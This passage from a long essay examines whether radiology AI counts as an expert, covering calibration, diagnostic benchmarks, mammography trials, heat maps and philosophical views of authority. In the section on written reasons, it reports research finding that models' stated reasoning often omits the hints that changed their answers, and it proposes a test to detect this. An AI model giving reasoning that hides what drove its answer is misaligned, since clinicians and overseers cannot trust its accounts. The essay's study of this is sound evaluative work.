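| PMC-VQA (new) | 45.5% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (new, hardest) | 23.8% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On new data, the calibration gain held up well, but most of the discrimination gain was lost. On the hardest set, the AUC is at chance, so the model's confidence reflects how often it is wrong but does not distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones. This is not surprising, because its 23.8% accuracy is about what guessing among four options would give, and confidence cannot identify which guesses will be correct.

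In a simulation, Senoglu and colleagues had the trained model give a recommendation only when its confidence was at least 6 out of 10. Per 100 patients, it gave 71 right recommendations and 3 wrong ones on the familiar set. On the hardest set it gave 25 wrong ones, down from 76 for the untrained model. But its confidence there didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so about three in four of the recommendations it still made would have been wrong. A hospital that set the threshold on familiar cases, where only 3 in 74 recommendations were wrong, would have had no warning of this.

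They also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the model handles most cases and refers the least certain to a clinician. On the familiar set, it referred 10.6% of cases. More than nine in ten of these were real errors, and they made up half of all the model's errors. Per 1,000 cases, 106 would go to a clinician and about 98 errors would remain among the other 894. The untrained model referred almost no cases.

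Written reports are harder, because a report can be partly right. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained MedGemma to end each chest X-ray report with a confidence from 0 to 10. A second language model graded the report against the radiologist's, and the training rewarded confidence close to that grade. The calibration error fell from 0.64 to 0.11 on X-rays from the training collection, and from 0.31 to 0.03 on X-rays from a collection not used in training.

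This is the best evidence so far that a calibration gain can survive a change of data, but the gain was less useful than it looks. The reports were poor, with an average grade of about 0.25 out of 1, so much of the improvement could come from the model learning to state low confidence in general. In a version that rated every sentence, 42% of sentences were correct overall, compared with 64% of the 53 sentences given full confidence, so a radiologist would still have to check those. When three raters judged 50 reports, the correlation between the model's confidence and their ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which is still weak. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest flagging doubtful sentences for review rather than deleting them, since many are correct.

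### What a hard exam leaves out

The RadLE cases are hard, but they aren't unfamiliar to an expert in the Dreyfus sense. The two radiologists who chose the first 50 had both seen such cases recently. These cases are "spot diagnoses", each with one diagnosis that the image alone can establish, so they test the recognition that the Dreyfuses attribute to proficient and expert performers. The selection rules for the first version excluded cases with many possible diagnoses or a need for other tests, where a radiologist's deliberation matters more.

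An assessor can add images that do not settle the diagnosis, such as a film that cuts off the part in question or one that fits three diseases equally well. An expert would answer "I don't know" to these, and any confident diagnosis is an error. The set also needs plenty of routine films. The RadLE developers chose cases for their difficulty, so a model's handover rate on them does not show how many ordinary films it would pass to a radiologist. A system that hands over a third of its normal chest X-rays saves little work.

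The test also uses single images, whereas radiologists at work can settle a doubt by checking the patient's history, looking at earlier scans or phoning the ward. Lacking this information probably lowers both human and model scores, though nobody has measured which it lowers more. The 200 cases are spread over CT, MRI and X-rays, which leaves too few of any one condition to show where a system's limits lie. A hospital with a particular use in mind needs to know those limits.

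Radiologists are an imperfect standard too. They earned just under half of the possible points on RadLE 2.0. They could have done so by answering 99 cases correctly with full confidence and declining the rest, or by answering all 200 with full confidence and getting about 51 wrong. It's impossible to tell which from the total alone, and only the first would make them a model of self-knowledge. Experts can also fail to sense that a case is not normal. In Williams's experiment, two-thirds of the radiologists checking for lung cancer missed a large breast mass. The assessor should therefore give the hospital's own radiologists the same confidence scale and the same option to decline cases as the system.

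How readers respond to the model's confidence also matters. In a South Korean experiment, 10 readers judged 100 chest cases with advice from a language model. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that high model confidence was associated with correct decisions, but that the researchers thought expertise might protect readers against persuasive explanations of wrong answers. If so, a confident error is most dangerous when a junior doctor is reading at night, so any trial of the handover should include junior doctors among its readers.

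## Testing performance in clinical practice

The Dreyfuses held that skill shows itself in real situations and that laboratory tasks can hide it. A benchmark can hide a software system's ability too, for instance by withholding earlier scans that the system could have used. It can also make a system look more capable than it is, because someone has already done part of the work by picking the image, writing the question and making sure that an answer exists. Dominic King, a doctor who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, made the second point about multiple-choice tests in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

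The benefits of AI can be smaller in a working hospital than in a simulation. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a simulation of software that moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue. The average wait for a report on a collapsed lung fell 56%, from 80 to 36 minutes. When a hospital used AI in a similar way for CT scans that showed blood clots in the lungs, the average wait fell 21%, from 60 to 48 minutes. The diseases and scans were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but interruptions such as phone calls may also explain part of the gap.

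### The job around the image

Suppose one half of a chest X-ray is completely white. If the patient came in breathless this morning, the lung may have collapsed or be surrounded by fluid, and someone should act at once. If a surgeon removed that lung two months ago, the radiologist expects the white half, because the empty space slowly fills with fluid. The radiologist then mainly needs to compare the film with last week's. If the fluid level has dropped, the sealed end of the airway may be leaking, and the radiologist should ring the surgeon.

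A radiologist uses the patient's history, the earlier films, the referring doctor's question, and a view of what should happen next, as well as the image. The radiologist has to weigh an AI tool's output along with these. Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors evaluate a computer's advice against everything else they know about the patient.

A program that sees only the film isn't given the patient's history, but it may still pick up some of it from pacemakers, wires and surgical clips, which show up on X-rays. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* tested how much this matters, using hospital discharge summaries written before each film to estimate how likely each finding was before anyone looked at the film. For several findings, the models did best on patients who were very unlikely to have the condition and much worse on patients who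 were more likely to have it. Performance dropped sharply on a test set balanced so that the earlier notes no longer predicted the answer.

A program can score well on a test without telling doctors anything they couldn't learn from the patient's record. Suppose 500 patients have heart failure in their records and 60% of them have fluid in the lungs today. Another 500 have no such record, and 5% of them have fluid. A program that only recognises patients in the first group, perhaps from their pacemakers, and flags all of them will correctly flag 300 of the 325 patients with fluid and correctly clear 475 of the 675 without. Its sensitivity is 92%, its specificity 70% and its AUC 0.81. But it gives everyone within a group the same result, so it adds nothing for a doctor who has read the record.

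Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients whose records make the disease equally likely. If the AUC stays high among the 500 with heart failure, the software adds information the doctor doesn't already have.

General models can take the patient's history as text, and how well they use it seems to depend on how much of the case they have. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested language models on successive parts of a doctor's reasoning. According to HealthDay (2026), the models named the final diagnosis accurately but did worse at listing the diagnoses a doctor should consider. This is a concern for radiology because a radiologist often reads the first scan before the other results are in and has to report which diagnoses are still possible.

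### A consultation with a simulated patient

Microsoft has tested an AI system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), that has to gather its own facts. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system in detail.

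Each case began with a description of two or three sentences, such as one of a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his lungs. At each turn, the system could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full record and released only the information the system requested. It refused vague requests such as "blood work" but answered requests for a specific blood test. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers added up the cost of the tests.

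MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second picks tests that would separate them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, ordered a test to confirm it, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

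The final study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical cases from emergency department records. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the hard cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases right, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist doctors who could look things up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors without textbooks or the internet scored 22% on the hard cases.

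Neither memorised cases nor lenient grading by the automatic judge explains these large gaps. In the 2025 version, the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. Doctors who regraded 112 diagnoses disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

The choice of comparison doctors matters more. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists, but the journal's cases cover every specialty. In practice these doctors would have referred many of the patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The doctors' score also depended on the test conditions: it changed by 14 points depending on whether they could look things up.

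The Dreyfuses would have been especially suspicious of the emergency result. Doctors who name the right diagnosis in fewer than half of typical cases are either much worse than their patients think or working under conditions that hide their skill. In the 2025 version, they typed questions into a chat window and never saw the patient. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and couldn't wait overnight to see what developed. Emergency doctors don't usually work through text alone, as language models do. This objection offers a reason for the large 33-point gap but doesn't show how much of it these conditions account for.

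The journal cases in the simulation also included no one who was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that was not there. When the system or a doctor ordered a test missing from the original record, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. A panel of doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented, and found eight that were possibly inappropriate and none that gave the diagnosis away. This makes leaks unlikely, but an invented normal result may not match what the test would have shown in the real patient.

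The important limitation for radiology is that the gatekeeper answered in words. A system that ordered a chest CT received a description of the findings, so a radiologist had already read the scan. MAI-DxO was therefore tested on choosing tests and reaching a diagnosis, which an image classifier doesn't do, but not on reading images. An assessor could test both by running the same cases twice, once with the written findings and once with the scans. The fall in accuracy would show how much the system depends on a radiologist's reading.

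Examining how the system behaves is similar to the whole-case test, in which the assessor checks whether a judgement changes when the facts do. Nori and colleagues looked at cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed, and found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to stay with its first impression. But o3 alone already got 78.6% of the cases right, and the panel raised this only to 81.9%, while cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735, so most of the diagnostic ability was in the underlying model. The panel reconsidered partly because of an instruction to play a sceptical colleague, and the Dreyfuses would probably have credited this reconsidering to the designers.

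Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Breast screening

Testing has gone much further in breast screening, where trials involve real patients and outcomes. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The most important measure of what they miss is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. This measure avoids the problem of whose diagnosis to trust, because these cancers come to light regardless of what the radiologists reported.

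The main trial is MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI, and analysed 105,915. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

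Over two years there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% reduction amounts to about 82 cancers against 93. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big in about four trials out of ten. The trial's main purpose was to show that reading with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. It is still uncertain whether AI prevents interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of the aggressive types, but these are subsets of the same 175 cancers, so each percentage is based on even fewer cases.

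The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Those figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. This agrees with the 29% increase that *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) cites from an earlier analysis. An interim analysis also found that radiologists did 44% less screen reading.

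Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating them does harm. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish these cases, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Results from the next round of screening would help, since a group whose cancers were merely found early should have fewer the next time.

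The German PRAIM study is larger but less tightly controlled. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The study counted only cancers found at screening, not those that appeared afterwards.

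The software did a different part of the work in each of these studies and in a third, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes.

| Study | What the AI did | What the radiologists did |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious places | Read every mammogram at least once and decided whom to recall |
| PRAIM | Labelled many mammograms as probably normal, and sent an alert when a radiologist passed one that it rated highly suspicious | Kept to double reading, and could overrule the label or the alert |
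| Additional reader | Checked mammograms after two radiologists had agreed not to recall the woman | Read everything twice, and a further radiologist settled the cases the AI flagged |

The alert in PRAIM led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in nine of those in the AI group. The additional reader found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women with few extra recalls. In both roles the AI adds a check to the radiologists' reading, and its mistakes do little harm because a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm. The AI's role in MASAI carries more risk. A low score there means that only one radiologist reads the scan, so if the software tends to miss a certain kind of cancer, the women who have it also lose the second radiologist who might have caught it. The trial's interval-cancer result is valuable mainly because it would have revealed such missed cancers if they had been common.

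*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also describes a simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms in which AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. This cut second readings by up to 87% and kept screening performance steady. But the simulation doesn't account for how radiologists might change their behaviour if they knew that software would be the only check on them.

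### Clearing normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

No woman in these screening studies was cleared by software alone. Some developers want to let software clear chest X-rays by itself, because many are normal and reading them takes time. The psychological argument for this is that people are bad at supervising a machine that is usually right. RSNA describes a plan by Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar that would therefore give radiologists and AI separate roles. In two of their three models, the AI and the radiologist handle different steps of the same case. In the third, they divide the cases, so the AI might clear the normal films by itself and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

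Autonomous clearing is a narrower task than diagnosis, because the AI only has to pick out films that it can classify as normal with very high confidence. Every doubtful film goes to a human, which makes autonomous clearing a practical handover test.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested a commercial product on stored films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which films were normal. The AI classified 120 of the 429 normal films (28%) as normal, along with 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. Radiologists had identified 93.5% of the critical films in their original reports, while the AI referred 99.8% of them to a human.

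The AI's advantage over the radiologists is smaller than it looks. The radiologists' reports mentioned an abnormality on only 72% of the abnormal films, against 99% for the AI. But radiologists write to answer the referring doctor's question, and they often leave out known findings such as an old scar. The comparison used a list of everything visible, so it counted these sensible omissions as misses. The AI also had an easier task, because it could send on any doubtful film, and it sent on 92% of the films.

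The benefit also depends heavily on who the patients are. In Denmark, 72% of the films were abnormal, so the AI cleared only 130 films, 10 of them (8%) by mistake. If a clinic sent 1,000 films, 800 of them normal, and the AI performed equally well, it would clear 224 normal films and about two abnormal ones. Fewer than 1% of its clearances would be wrong, and a radiologist would have about 226 fewer films to read. But clinic patients may have subtler disease than hospital patients, in which case the AI would miss more abnormal films than this calculation assumes.

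The study used old films that a radiologist had already reported, so it could not show what happens when a machine is the only reader. A live trial would need to follow the cleared patients for months and count the diseases that appear, as MASAI did with interval cancers. If errors occurred at a rate of ten in 130 and most were minor, the trial would also need many thousands of patients to estimate the rate of critical errors reliably.

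### Doing a job well and being an expert

A trial like MASAI shows that software and radiologists working together give reliable results in a defined role. The women benefit whether or not the software sees a breast as an expert does, so a health service may reasonably need no further evidence. Judging the software's expertise is harder, because the results also depend on the radiologists' skill. An assessor can't tell from the trial how much the software contributed by sorting the mammograms and how much by marking suspicious places, or how many of its mistakes the radiologists corrected.

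Software that relies on brittle pattern matching could also do well in a trial. If it relied partly on some feature of the mammography machines, it would do well as long as the clinics kept those machines. This is less likely in a large trial than on a benchmark, because machines and patients vary more over two years than in a fixed set of images, but only a test on other equipment can rule it out.

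Skilled software can also fail a trial because of how people use it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography study in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experts were no less likely than trainees to be misled when the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a finding they had got right. Doctors who distrust a good system may ignore it and lose its benefit. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at a large practice, recommends tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. She told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to someone who accepted 99% of the results from a tool that is only 95% accurate.

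A trial result applies to the role, team and software version that were tested. According to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the MASAI trial tested Transpara 1.7.0 on women screened from 2021 onwards and published its final results in January 2026. A hospital buying the product now may well be offered a later version, and a retrained network can behave differently even when its benchmark score has not changed. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update is impractical. The hospital can instead keep a set of past mammograms from women whose later health it knows, including those who developed interval cancers, and test each new version on them before switching to it.

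## Must an expert explain, understand and answer for its judgements?

Suppose a program that has done well in tests and trials flags a chest film that looks normal to the radiologist on duty. She wants to know why, but the program gives only a score of 0.93. If a senior colleague had said "I don't like the look of that lung" and could add nothing more, she would probably have looked again and might have ordered a CT scan. The Dreyfuses would have supported the colleague, since in their account experts often can't explain their judgements. Whether we should also accept unexplained judgements from an equally accurate program depends on why we accept them from people.

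Engineers and philosophers call such a program a black box, even if nobody is hiding how it works. A person with a copy of the network can read every weight and repeat the arithmetic, but a list of several million multiplications doesn't explain why an image should raise suspicion of cancer.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for the allowance in 2019. Funer (2022) summarises it in *The Deception of Certainty* as the claim that treatments with unknown mechanisms are the rule in modern medicine. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies a patient's mood. Relying on explanations has also done harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the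 cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well.

London concludes that accuracy should usually count for more than explanation. Suppose an opaque program finds 90 of 100 cancers, and a program whose rules a radiologist can follow finds 84. A hospital that picks the second for its clarity will miss six more cancers.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to the charge that choosing an interpretable program over a more accurate one is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build one. If radiologists act on 70% of the opaque program's correct alerts and 95% of the interpretable one's, patients benefit from 63 of the opaque program's alerts and 80 of the interpretable one's. But a good local record might persuade radiologists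 to act on more of the opaque program's alerts, which would reduce this advantage.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a network's accuracy can change with the scanner, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same substance in every hospital. London's proposal allows for this by restricting each system to the tasks for which testing has established its accuracy.

The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a model that is a harder case for London. It predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as safer than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care had lowered their death rate. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. London's defenders can rightly say that the model predicted deaths correctly under the usual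 care, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different question. But an accuracy test on the old records would not have revealed the problem, which the researchers noticed because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained a rule about asthma that they could read.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop the case for opaque systems into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. They take four signs of such a process from earlier work on computer simulations. The radiology examples in the table are not from their paper.

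| Sign of reliability | What it involves | Example in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with real data | Scoring a program against biopsies |
| Robustness analysis | Checking that a result isn't produced by some quirk of the model | Swapping films, or editing out a chest drain |
| History of use | Counting failures as well as successes | Interval cancers in a screening trial |
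| Expert knowledge | Relying on the judgement of people in the field | Radiologists deciding which findings matter |

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't remove the need for such evidence. An explanation of a black box usually comes from a second program, and a doctor then needs a reason to believe that program. This is a good argument against treating an explanation as proof. They are less clear about whether explanations matter at all. They say their theory doesn't require transparency, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

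They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a blood infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the program and want to keep the baby safe. Similarly, a correct estimate that a lung nodule has a 5% chance of being cancer doesn't settle whether to operate.

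### What supports a radiologist's hunch

The senior colleague's remark carries weight partly because of his record, but he also has training, feedback and colleagues behind him.

A radiologist's training matters because people learn skills in roughly the same order, so skill at reading one kind of film is some evidence of skill at reading others, but a network's record on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

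Radiologists have less of an advantage in feedback than one might expect, because they hear about few of the cancers they miss. A network in training gets a label for every film, though some labels are wrong. A hospital can also test a network on 10,000 stored films with known outcomes before relying on it, which it could never ask of a new radiologist.

Colleagues make the biggest difference, because they can question the expert. Funer argues that a patient who can't judge a doctor's medical knowledge can still ask what the evidence is and whether the advice is consistent, and that the doctor has a duty to answer. He also describes a gap between medical statistics and the individual patient, which doctors narrow by drawing on their background knowledge. The radiologist on duty could ask her colleague whether he would still worry if he knew the patient had had radiotherapy to that lung, but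 she can't ask an image classifier. Funer accepts that accuracy is often enough, and thinks the need for reasons depends on the decision.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack signs such as hesitation and self-doubt, which help us notice when a human authority is failing. This is too strong as a general claim, since software can report its confidence. But the general models that Byun and colleagues tested were all overconfident, so that warning was often missing when a doctor would have needed it.

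We can accept an unexplained judgement from a program on tasks where it has a tested record, as we do from a colleague. We also reasonably assume that a colleague is competent at neighbouring tasks, but that assumption isn't safe for a program.

### Heat maps

Many radiology programs offer some explanation, most commonly a heat map, which colours the parts of a film that most affected the score. One method is to calculate how much the score *p* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For pixel *i*, with brightness *xᵢ*, this is the slope ∂*p*/∂*xᵢ*, and the program colours the pixels with the steepest slopes.

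Slopes describe only what happens near the film in question. Imagine a network for collapsed lungs that computes

score = the smaller of 1 and (*d* + *e*)

where *d* is 1 if a chest drain is visible and *e* is 1 if the edge of the collapsed lung is visible. On a film with both, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. A slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero and the heat map is blank, although the network responds to both signs. Erasing the drain completely doesn't change the score either, so an assessor might wrongly conclude that the drain doesn't matter. Erasing the lung edge and leaving the drain would expose the shortcut, because the score would still be 1. Some methods of drawing heat maps avoid the problem of zero slopes, but they have other limitations.

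The philosopher Eamon Duede discusses these methods in an article on why scientists trust neural networks (Duede (2022), *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*). He objects that a heat map doesn't contain the network's reasons. The map estimates how the score would respond to small changes, so the viewer has to infer what the network was responding to. We don't learn a human expert's reasons by estimating how she would have answered a slightly different question.

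Duede also cites a 2018 experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and some popular methods still produced nearly the same map. Those maps can't have shown what the network had learned. Other methods passed this check.

Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network's output, not which features in those parts did. A chest drain usually lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a bright patch there could reflect either the collapse itself or the drain, which is a shortcut. The boxes that general models draw to mark a disease are also weak evidence, since they often miss it.

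Heat maps are still useful for finding shortcuts the network may be using. If a map highlights a text marker in the corner of the film, the assessor can erase the marker and see whether the score changes. But a sensible-looking map doesn't rule out shortcuts.

### Written reasons from models and from people

Written reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, but it may not reflect what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The questions weren't about medical images, and newer models may differ.

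The evidence from radiology is less direct but suggests the same conclusion. Models have described images that nobody supplied, and GPT-5 called one RadLE film normal after describing signs of disease in it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, uses "Epistemia" for the wider danger that readers accept fluent text in place of an evaluation of the evidence.

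An assessor could run the hint experiment on chest films. Suppose a model calls 100 films normal. The assessor then adds a line to each request saying that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model changes its answer on 30 of them. The doctor's suspicion is legitimate evidence, so changing some answers may be reasonable. But if only 8 of the 30 written explanations mention that suspicion, the other 22 omit what the assessor knows changed the answer.

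People can also misidentify the reasons for their judgements. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choices by quality, and none mentioned position. Choosing stockings is not like reading films, but radiologists can also respond to something they can't identify. They have sensed cancer in half a second without being able to say where it was. A radiologist who senses a problem first and finds a suspicious shadow afterwards may sincerely report the shadow as her reason.

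A radiologist's explanation can justify her judgement well even if it poorly describes how she reached it. If she writes "irregular 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe", another radiologist can look there and agree or disagree without knowing whether she noticed the nodule first or started with a vague feeling.

By this standard, a model's written reasons can be useful even when they don't reflect what drove the answer, provided a radiologist can check them against the film. They become dangerous when checking is difficult or the reader is inexperienced, since a plausible reason for a wrong answer may be more persuasive than a score alone. An assessor needs the hint experiment, or something like it, to place the model on the Dreyfus scale, because a performer at any stage could give a good justification.

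### What the word "expert" requires

Nodine and Mello-Thoms define expertise by consistent and accurate diagnosis. The psychologist Anders Ericsson similarly looked for superior performance that people could reproduce on typical tasks in their field. On these accounts, a program doesn't need reasons or understanding to be an expert.

One objection to defining expertise by performance is that a thermometer is consistently accurate, yet nobody calls it an expert. A defender can answer that taking a temperature isn't representative of a doctor's work, whereas detecting collapsed lungs on all sorts of films is at least part of a radiologist's. Requiring consistency also rules out a program that does well at one hospital and badly at the next. A performance account can therefore exclude brittle pattern matching without making claims about minds, if the tasks are varied enough. But someone has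 to choose the tasks, and vendors have an incentive to choose easy ones.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that performance isn't enough for expertise, which also requires a relation to understanding that AI systems don't have. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it.

Understanding shows in behaviour. A radiologist who understands why fluid settles at the bottom of the chest can predict how the film would change if the patient lay down. An assessor can put many such questions to a general model. We check people's understanding with similar questions, so if the model answers them all, anyone who still denies that it understands has to say what is missing. Ferrario and his colleagues could reasonably reply that a person's correct answers rarely have any explanation other than understanding,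 whereas the same questions and answers may have been in a language model's training text. The questions therefore need to be new, and even then correct answers would not settle whether understanding requires more than the ability to answer.

Ferrario and colleagues allow that a person and an AI system can together form an expert if the person makes the system part of her own thinking. The MASAI trial is a good example, since its results come from radiologists and software working together. But radiologists using the software can also accept its wrong suggestions, so a hospital would have to test each pairing rather than assume that a good doctor with a good program makes an expert.

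Other philosophers give up the word "expert" and ask whether AI can be an epistemic authority, meaning a source that someone has good reason to believe. According to Lange, an expert has to be better than most people in the community, while an authority only has to be in a much better position than the person who relies on it. A program could therefore be an authority for a junior doctor but not for a chest radiologist.

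Definitions of an authority usually require beliefs or an intention to inform, which AI probably lacks. The philosopher Rico Hauswald drops these conditions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) reports that Hauswald counts anything as an authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough for someone to adopt the belief it suggests. Bell objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, and so reduces authority to reliability.

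Hauswald could accept this result. Someone who wants to know how old a tree is should believe the rings, and calling them an authority does no harm. But the objection does show that if "authority" only means "reliable on this question", a hospital learns nothing from the label beyond the test results. *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, summarises Ferrario and colleagues as allowing AI at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

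Kerasidou and Kerasidou deny that AI has even authority. They locate a doctor's authority in the scientific method behind medical practice, and adapt the idea, from Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, that an authority gives us access to a practice we couldn't take part in ourselves. They argue that medicine looks for causes whereas AI finds statistical correlations, so AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice. London's examples are the best answer, because doctors who prescribed aspirin before anyone understood it were also relying on an observed association, and they still had authority. But drug trials establish that a drug causes the benefit, even if nobody knows how, and there is no comparable evidence for a network that has learned to spot chest drains.

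Duede instead argues that trust in deep learning doesn't fit our trust in instruments or in experts. He says a good record isn't enough by itself, partly because equally accurate networks can behave differently in use, as D'Amour and colleagues showed.

He then considers two kinds of instrument. A mercury thermometer works through a physical process, and people could rely on it before they had a theory of heat, because mercury expands whether or not anyone understands why. A computer simulation follows a procedure, and people can rely on it because they know the principles behind that procedure. A network also follows a procedure, but nobody knows what principles its learned weights embody, or when those principles would fail.

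Trust in a human expert ultimately depends on someone being able to examine the reasons for the expert's claim. A physicist can believe a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Duede argues that nobody can examine a neural network's reasons, even if we grant that it has them.

This last step fits poorly with the Dreyfus model. Mathematicians publish proofs, but a Dreyfus expert may have no reasons that could be published. If trust in experts always had to rest on reasons that someone could examine, we couldn't trust the senior colleague's hunch or the ballistics expert's certainty. Duede could reply that we check such people by looking at the film ourselves or following the patient's progress. But we can check a network's answers in the same way.

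Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue instead that "instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. They also say that people who compare AI with experts don't have to show that AI *is* an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. This seems right for radiology, where a hospital can calibrate a program like an instrument and question its judgement like a colleague's. Duede himself is optimistic that scientists can be justified in relying on networks. He expects the justification to come from observing networks and experimenting on them, which describes the shortcut test fairly well.

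### When to follow a better reader

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that clinicians would have an obligation, at least on the face of it, to agree with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Under the strictest version of this view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, the doctor should replace her own reasons with the program's answer, because mixing in her own weaker judgement would only lower the accuracy.

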